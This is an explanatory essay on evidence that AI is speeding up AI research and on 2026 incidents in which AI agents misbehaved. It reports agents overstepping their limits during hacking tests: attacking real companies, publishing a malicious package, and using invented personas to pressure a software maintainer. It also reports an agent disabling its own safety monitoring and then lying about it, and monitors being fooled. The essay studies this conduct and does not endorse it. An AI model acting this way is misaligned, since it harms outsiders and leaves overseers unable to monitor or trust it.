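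The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

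Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on this index, and Ord's warning about chess ratings applies here too, since progress that speeds up on one scale can be steady on another.

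The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models released and tested since then make that argument hard to maintain. The finding also surprised some people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

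METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in AI progress, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In late 2025, other factors probably mattered more than AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Meanwhile, engineers merge eight times as much code, and researchers think they produce four times as much. The gains are smaller on measures closer to actual progress in AI, as one would expect if code was only one of several things holding it back.

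METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything confidential, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to point out where they depended on redacted material, but outsiders can't check that material. METR also acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw everything might still disagree with METR's conclusions.

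METR's work did show how much a public statement can leave out. In a public report that August, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. That wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a speed-up of 1.2 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

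In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

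Anthropic's claim about the present therefore has good support, but only at one company and for tasks with clear answers. Cotra's extrapolation is conditional, so it holds only if its condition is met.

### From faster to runaway

A lab can double its pace without starting an intelligence explosion, which requires each round of improvement to bring the next one sooner. If AI took over all the programming and nothing else, progress would speed up and then settle at the new rate, because an even better AI programmer would have nothing left to take over.

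Whether it does depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI work a lab gets out of a given set of chips. Imagine that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. Then the loop works like this:

1. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
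2. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. To double efficiency again, the lab has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.
3. With 2^(1/r) times the work and twice the speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. This is the same dividing line as k = 1 in the equations from the 2008 debate. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows:

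| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With r at 1.2, progress runs away, fitting infinitely many doublings into about nine years, but for the first few years it would be hard to tell from steady progress. An explosion within months requires a much faster start as well as an r above 1. Even if the first doubling takes only three months, ten doublings at r = 1.2, which multiply efficiency by about a thousand, take 19 months.

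Nobody knows r well, because labs have increased their staff, chips and software efficiency at the same time, making it hard to work out how much each contributed. r may also change as software improves. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with every doubling of efficiency, the acceleration ends after four doublings, when software is 16 times as efficient as at the start. Ord points out more generally that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually explode.

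A lab that repeatedly doubles its efficiency gets a huge number of AI researchers, but they may be no more intelligent than the first one. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even without additional hardware.

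### Are there enough chips?

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need chips, and a million more researchers would have to share the same chips. This is the compute (computing power) bottleneck objection. If half the time in a research project goes to experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. If experiments take a tenth of the time, the pace could rise at most tenfold.

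METR's report is the best evidence so far on how tight this limit is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled Anthropic's pace without running out of chips. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the objection, including some that economists have endorsed, but not a bottleneck that takes effect a little later, which he always found the most plausible kind.

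The arithmetic supports his caution. If AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, experiments of fixed length can't have taken up more than about 56 per cent of the original time. If they took up half, progress could never exceed twice the old rate, and Anthropic would already be close to that limit. The company also presumably kept adding chips throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but that doesn't show what AI researchers could do if the growth stopped.

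Forethought replies that experiments don't have a fixed length. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the supply of experiments as constant. But the supply grows this way only as fast as efficiency improves, so it can't sustain a loop in which efficiency gains keep slowing.

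Davidson raises the harder possibility that some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs, so no number of small experiments would find them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Davidson counts as evidence against this worry. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so other people have to rely on METR's judgment.

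In practice, the number of chips isn't fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models a wider loop in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these effects can offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. So a loop that would stall with software alone might keep going if it includes chip design and investment. It would also be slower, because chip factories take time to build.

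### How short can a round get?

In the simple model, an r above 1 makes efficiency infinite by a definite date. Ord pointed out that this can happen only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough. If the first round lasts a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite.

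Whether ability reaches infinity in a finite time depends much less on how much each round adds than on how quickly the rounds shorten. Adding the same amount each round is enough if they shorten fast enough, but if they don't, ability stays finite even when every round multiplies it by a million.

Ord doubts that real rounds can shorten that far, but a minimum length rules out less than it may seem to. Suppose each round doubles software efficiency, r is 1.2, and no round can take less than six months. The rounds shorten from twelve months to six over about five years, by which time software is 128 times as efficient. After that, efficiency doubles every six months. Efficiency would have become infinite after a little over nine years without the minimum, and even with it, software is some 32,000 times as efficient by then, so the minimum would do little to help a government that had hoped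 for time to prepare.

Ord's result is more useful as a warning against inferring a coming singularity from acceleration. An AI's ability could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on for ever without reaching a singularity, though many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for one. METR found a single increase in pace, which is even weaker evidence of a coming singularity.

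He also thinks an explosion might stop well before the limits of intelligence, because neural networks may be far from the best way to use a given number of chips, or because the data to train some skills don't exist. Recent progress has relied heavily on training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On other tasks, performance may level off however efficient the software becomes.

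### Naam's estimate

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is normally optimistic about technology, offers the most direct challenge to the loop's strength. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates from the best current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

He argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive scores, because labs have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. He adds that real research is harder than benchmark tasks. As the remaining problems get harder, he argues, better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. Thorstad made a similar argument about computer chips.

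If strength in Naam's sense is proportional to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 16 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took one year, the second would take 16, unless the lab bought more chips. Automation would speed up AI research briefly, and after that progress would depend on hardware again.

Naam wrote in September, six weeks before METR's report, and one of his arguments was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Progress at Anthropic now does show signs of accelerating, which weakens his case. It doesn't refute the estimate, because a weak loop can still produce one large speed-up while AI is taking over work that people used to do. The estimate will look much worse if the pace doubles again after AI has taken over most of that work. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated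 AI, and that everyone needs better data.

Davidson's reaction to METR's report helps explain why sensible people read it so differently. He takes it as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He was most surprised by how much extra research labour came from a moderate rise in the models' scores.

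Davidson also has an argument for people who doubt that AI is behind the faster progress. If research effort didn't increase much, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than before, which also makes the loop stronger. A sceptic can answer that the easier progress may have been temporary. Davidson's own example is the gain from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A new method often brings a burst of easy improvements, which may end before AI takes over the research.

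Patel has moved further. Earlier this year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030, and thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months. He was impressed by AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and expects similar progress in AI research.

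*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a reader who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of it. Patel agrees that today's models can't take over white-collar work in general, because they lack some basic abilities to learn. His forecast for AI research therefore depends on how much that research resembles mathematics. Making training code run faster resembles it closely, since anyone can time the result. Choosing which experiment should get a month of computing power is less like mathematics, and in Anthropic's own test of such choices, the models did worse than researchers who were choosing well.

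In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, says he is increasingly sceptical that people concerned with AI safety are having the right discussion. He had already said in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion. Slower progress could well produce equally capable AI in the end, but the speed still determines how much time people have to find out whether a model is safe before its successor replaces it.

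### Who gets to see the evidence

Among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading labs, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026). Lab staff may know better because they use models that nobody else can, but they may also be biased because they have chosen careers that make more sense if AI is about to become extremely powerful. The interviews ended just before the period in which METR found a faster pace, so neither group was reacting to it.

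Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep their best systems for coding and research private. METR's estimate already depends on such systems. The researchers disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI development must not cross, but almost all favoured more transparency.

The September paper recommends that governments require reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and how labs divide their research spending. Ord would also require reports on how long each round of improvement takes, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A lab could probably publish those durations without giving away its methods. They would show whether the rounds are getting shorter, which a benchmark index can't measure.

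## Do recent cases of agents misbehaving fit the escape story?

A lab that hands its research to AI agents needs them to follow instructions for hours unsupervised. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute all reported agents that failed to do so. Some broke into real organisations' systems, one tried to trick a real programmer, and two weakened the monitoring that might have caught them. These agents acted in the world, so people can compare their actions with the early writers' predictions.

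### The test in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was running hacking exercises in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses, to see the most the models could do.

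Seven models made 122 attempts in total. In ten of these, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against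 a real person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look unsolvable within the rules. But these problems can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

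### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic had already found similar cases of its own, and in September it published an assessment of four incidents, all from hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after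 it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). (AISI's count of 19 actions is unrelated.) In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

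On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026). Both agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so.

### How close is the resemblance?

In the old escape story, the machine improves itself, pursues a goal it will not give up, hides that goal while it is weak, and ends up too powerful for anyone to stop.

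Neither AISI nor Anthropic describes an agent that rewrote or retrained itself. The closest case was an agent in AISI's test that left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts, which gave them a head start but did not make them more intelligent.

The agents also did not pursue goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge it had given them. No agent in these runs is known to have continued a project after its task ended.

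The evidence on concealment is more mixed. Mythos 5 used invented people to deceive an outsider who stood between it and the flag, but AISI does not say that the model tried to hide anything from the testers. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four earlier incidents. The OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening its monitoring is closer to the escape story, because both the act and the lie interfered with oversight. Anthropic also reports that, in follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

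An agent can also escape notice without trying to hide. Anthropic has monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tested new versions on the Python incident, they missed it because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

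These cases differ from the old escape story, in which people know that the machine has escaped but can't stop it. Here, people could easily have stopped the agents but didn't know that they needed to. In AISI's test, the misconduct went on from 25 to 28 July before anyone noticed, and the alert came from general network security because nobody was watching the exercise itself. AISI stopped every run within an hour of that alert, and no agent had tried to break out of its isolated machine or attack the institute's own systems. Anthropic didn't find out about a January incident until August.

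### Replaying the attack

During the July attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it got a fact wrong, which is a different problem from being willing to harm someone. AISI tried to find out which it was by replaying the incident with the facts changed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

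An agent on a long task regularly summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there while another program, without internet access, simulated the outside world's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

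With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. A direct order therefore stopped the model most of the time, while information that should have led it to the same conclusion did not. Anthropic's replays of the Python incident were a little more encouraging, because Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous.

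Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favoured the view that the maintainer was not real. A merely confused model should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, which makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

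Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic found much the same thing by a different method. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the Python incident one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but it did so less well in the middle of a task that it would have had to end if it had recognised the system as real.

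Mythos 5 was not the only model to behave like this. AISI gave seven models the half-finished attack from July, and six of them frequently continued it in circumstances where, when asked, they said that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. AISI also built 100 new simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

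| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning differed. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might have overcome those obstacles, and its successors in the table did attack.

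The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is also hard to interpret, because their output mentions much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. This possibility came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. A model that behaves well because it detects the test may behave differently elsewhere, which is the worry behind Bostrom's treacherous turn. But real improvement would produce the same low rates of misbehaviour, and AISI says it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

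Suspecting that the surroundings are fake can have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Python incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may be a poor guide to how it would treat real people. But the July incident is a reason not to dismiss such results altogether, because Mythos 5 said much the same about a real maintainer.

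Mythos 5's conduct was almost the reverse of a treacherous turn. It misbehaved during a test, while it was still weak enough for one software maintainer to stop it. This is to be expected if machines start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, and it gave AISI the kind of warning that is missing from Bostrom's story.

### The chess robot or the stubborn employee?

Like Omohundro's chess robot, Mythos 5 sought resources for a task that someone else had given it. During the Python incident, it needed an account, which required things that cost money, so it went looking for money without being told to. Mythos 5 had no goal beyond the task, but this doesn't refute the early writers, because their argument was supposed to apply to harmless assigned goals too.

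But they predicted something broader. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different goals, and the agents in the AISI and Anthropic incidents all began with the same sort of goal. An agent that has to break into a computer will look for accounts, credentials and people to fool because that is how anyone would do it. The evidence would be much stronger if agents translating novels or doing bookkeeping began to look for the same things. AISI's agents also showed no sign of protecting themselves from shutdown or their goals from change, the two tendencies that would make a machine hardest to correct.

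OpenAI's monitoring cases fit the prediction better, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody can interrupt it. OpenAI said the cases might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. On this view, the agent is like an employee who props open a fire door to save time on a deadline, without any larger plan.

Much of the evidence from AISI and Anthropic supports the same conclusion. All the invalid arguments were for continuing the task. A direct order stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 trials. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the bias probably serves task completion, though they find this difficult to establish. The bias appears outside hacking too. Anthropic had earlier seen Claude Fable 5 rationalise price-fixing in a business simulation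 after describing it as unethical.

"Over-persistence" describes the behaviour but does not explain its cause. An obvious guess is that developers reward models for finishing tasks, so the models learn to treat obstacles, including rules, as things to get around. Anthropic looked for this in its training records and found examples of biased reasoning. These did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more exercises aimed at good conduct made it rarer. AISI's researchers also favour an explanation based on training, but they lacked access to the details needed to test it.

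Persistence and instrumental reasoning both involve an agent choosing means that its operators would have forbidden, and a monitor that the agent has weakened is equally weak whatever the reason. But a merely persistent agent should stop when the task is over or when someone tells it to, so people can manage it with clear rules, spending limits and supervision. An agent of the kind Bostrom described would treat those measures as further obstacles. Most of what AISI and Anthropic saw fits persistence, but the three trials in which Mythos 5 attacked despite a written order show that clear rules will not always be enough.

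Budgets, which Drexler's bounded services depend on, have a similar weakness. According to a summary in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Mythos 5 never captured the flag in any run where it went out of bounds, partly because it ran out of tokens, the units of text that set its budget. The budget ended the runs, but it was large enough for the agent to attack people first.

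### Did the stories teach the machines?

The early writing may also have helped cause the behavior it warns about, even if no one at a lab believed it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including arguments and stories about AI deceiving its makers. A model trained on this text might learn to predict that an AI assistant will deceive its makers, and then do so itself when told it is an AI assistant.

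Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They call it self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they credit to Alex Turner. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which took out about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. For the third, they added invented documents about AIs behaving badly to the ordinary text, making up roughly 1 per cent of the total. For the fourth, they instead added the same amount about AIs behaving well when the stakes were high.

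They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for many different ends. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from well-known texts on AI safety. One comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself, and asks the model what it would do in that position. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the other 1,503 back, to see whether any effect carried over to situations that the documents did not cover. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

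| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but the case for blaming frightening stories is weaker than the first two rows suggest. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including news reports and writing about friendly robots, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rationalist writing from that of science fiction or anything else. The model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the bad option 31 per cent of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of bad choices by six points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the others. Each scenario had two options, so choosing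 at random would have given a rate of 50 per cent, and even the worst model's rate was not much higher than that.

Documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect. Many of them describe a system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Training on these documents worked much better than training on none about the subject, so a developer who takes the hypothesis seriously can add stories in which the AI behaves well and doesn't need to remove the old arguments from the training data.

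After pretraining, developers train a model further to be a useful assistant, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model given the good examples. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Adding such documents only towards the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour, so the timing seems to matter, though nobody has a good explanation why.

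These models are much smaller than the ones in the incidents, and choosing between two sentences is very different from working on a hacking problem for thirty hours. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, and they did not use the reinforcement learning on which labs now rely. Their experiment makes the hypothesis plausible but does not link it to any of the 2026 cases. Anthropic searched its models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but found no definitive root cause. It did find that more training in good conduct helped, which fits the fourth model's results, although practising a task is different from reading about AI.

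Mythos 5 didn't sound much like a fictional rogue AI during the replays either. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it replied that the instruction file was a clue, because "exercise designers plant it to signal the intended attack path". It sounded like a contestant who is sure the organisers have hidden a solution. If the model was imitating anything, accounts of hacking competitions are a likelier source than *Superintelligence*. But the reasons a model gives may not be why it acts. A better test would be to train two capable models that differ only in the writing about AI in their training data, and run both through AISI's hundred exercises.

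### The lesson of the chimpanzees

In the 1970s, researchers tried to teach human language to apes. In one famous story, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have coined a name for the swan, or she may have noticed some water and a bird. Anecdotes like this impressed many people but did little to settle whether apes could learn language.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is in danger of going the same way. They warn against attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and descriptions, and working without a strong theory. They wrote the paper at AISI, and a year later a test by the institute produced the most striking anecdote.

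AISI's follow-up work answers the complaint about anecdotes fairly well. AISI acknowledges that it hand-picked the quotations in its report, but it bases its argument on controlled changes to one incident and on hundreds of runs across eight models. It also publishes results when nothing alarming happens. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed none. The objection that testers find only what they put in applied to the 2023 replication tests, but it doesn't apply to these incidents, because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone.

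The complaint about human traits still has some merit, and Anthropic has conceded part of it. In July the company said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Overstating a machine's human traits usually makes it seem more sinister, but crediting Claude with a sincere belief had made the attacks look like honest mistakes. "Motivated reasoning" is also a human term, but AISI at least ties it to whether a model's errors all favour continuing the task, which others can check. Anthropic looked for a hidden belief inside the network and found only weak hints.

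The research most lacks a good theory. Neither AISI nor Anthropic can explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the models before and after it, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Researchers who understood the cause could have predicted that such an exercise would be risky.

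The incidents at AISI and Anthropic don't meet Summerfield and colleagues' definition of scheming. Mythos 5 dealt with the maintainer covertly and strategically, but its goal came from the testers. Sceptics can therefore still doubt that today's models have secret plans, though an agent evidently doesn't need one to attack a stranger. AISI's evidence also comes entirely from hacking exercises, where the task is to attack something. It doesn't show how often an agent would attack a stranger if its job were to book flights or, as at the labs, to train the next model.

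## Is the labs' talk of autonomy belief, marketing or evidence?

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep people in control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, take this to mean that the builders don't trust themselves, or one another, to control what they are making.

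Companies seldom ask for limits on their own products. These executives may believe what the early rationalists believed. They may want to impress investors or get laws that suit them. Or they may be accurately describing what they have seen AI do, both when it works unsupervised and when it exceeds its authorisation. One person can do all of these at once, so it is more useful to ask what the executives would do differently if one of the explanations were false than to choose among them.

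### An inherited outlook

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case that the labs inherited their beliefs in a 2024 paper. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want minds to spread through space, and longtermists think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an account of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

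They also argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but can't properly test one whose purpose nobody has defined. This argument doesn't depend on where anyone's values came from. It is a fair objection to declaring a general system safe, but a weaker one to tests for particular dangers, such as whether an agent will attack a stranger's computer.

The science writer Adam Becker makes a related case in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he had once thought rationalists, effective altruists and believers in the singularity "mostly harmless", but changed his mind because people were taking them seriously. A review in Lawfare describes their ideas as a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction. Becker mainly objects that they expect limitless energy, time and resources. Physical limits surely exist, but AI could reach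 them just above human ability or far beyond it.

The record of who met, funded and worked with whom supports the view that the labs inherited their ideas about autonomy from early rationalists, and so does the timing of some of the labs' claims. Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", described a feedback loop of AI helping to build AI. According to an excerpt reproduced by Lockwood, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. He held this view ten months before the best public evidence for it, METR's outside check on Anthropic's pace, as one would expect if it rested on belief rather than evidence.

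But he also had access to Anthropic's internal data, and any forecast has to be made before the evidence is in. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. Fortune (2026) found that this was largely true at Anthropic, though it rated his predictions about AI's wider effects as less reliable than those about its abilities.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it, so knowing that an executive belongs to the "bundle" doesn't tell you what they will do. Gebru and Torres can reply that both groups believe superintelligence is possible and would decide humanity's future. That similarity is real, but it better explains why the labs discuss superintelligence than why they make any particular claim about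 it.

### A claim that might sell shares

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing around the start of June 2026 and went public in November. In June it also published *When AI builds itself*, which gave figures for how much of its code and research AI was doing. Investors who read that a company's product may soon design its own successors have an obvious reason to buy its shares. Futurism reacted sceptically in June, setting Anthropic's warnings about recursive self-improvement beside its attempt to restrict other people's AI research.

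Sincere believers can be useful to a company that only wants to sell its product, because warning that the product could end the world implies that it works. Becker titled his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", and Karpf praises the review in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut the industry down, but they can't control what investors take from their book.

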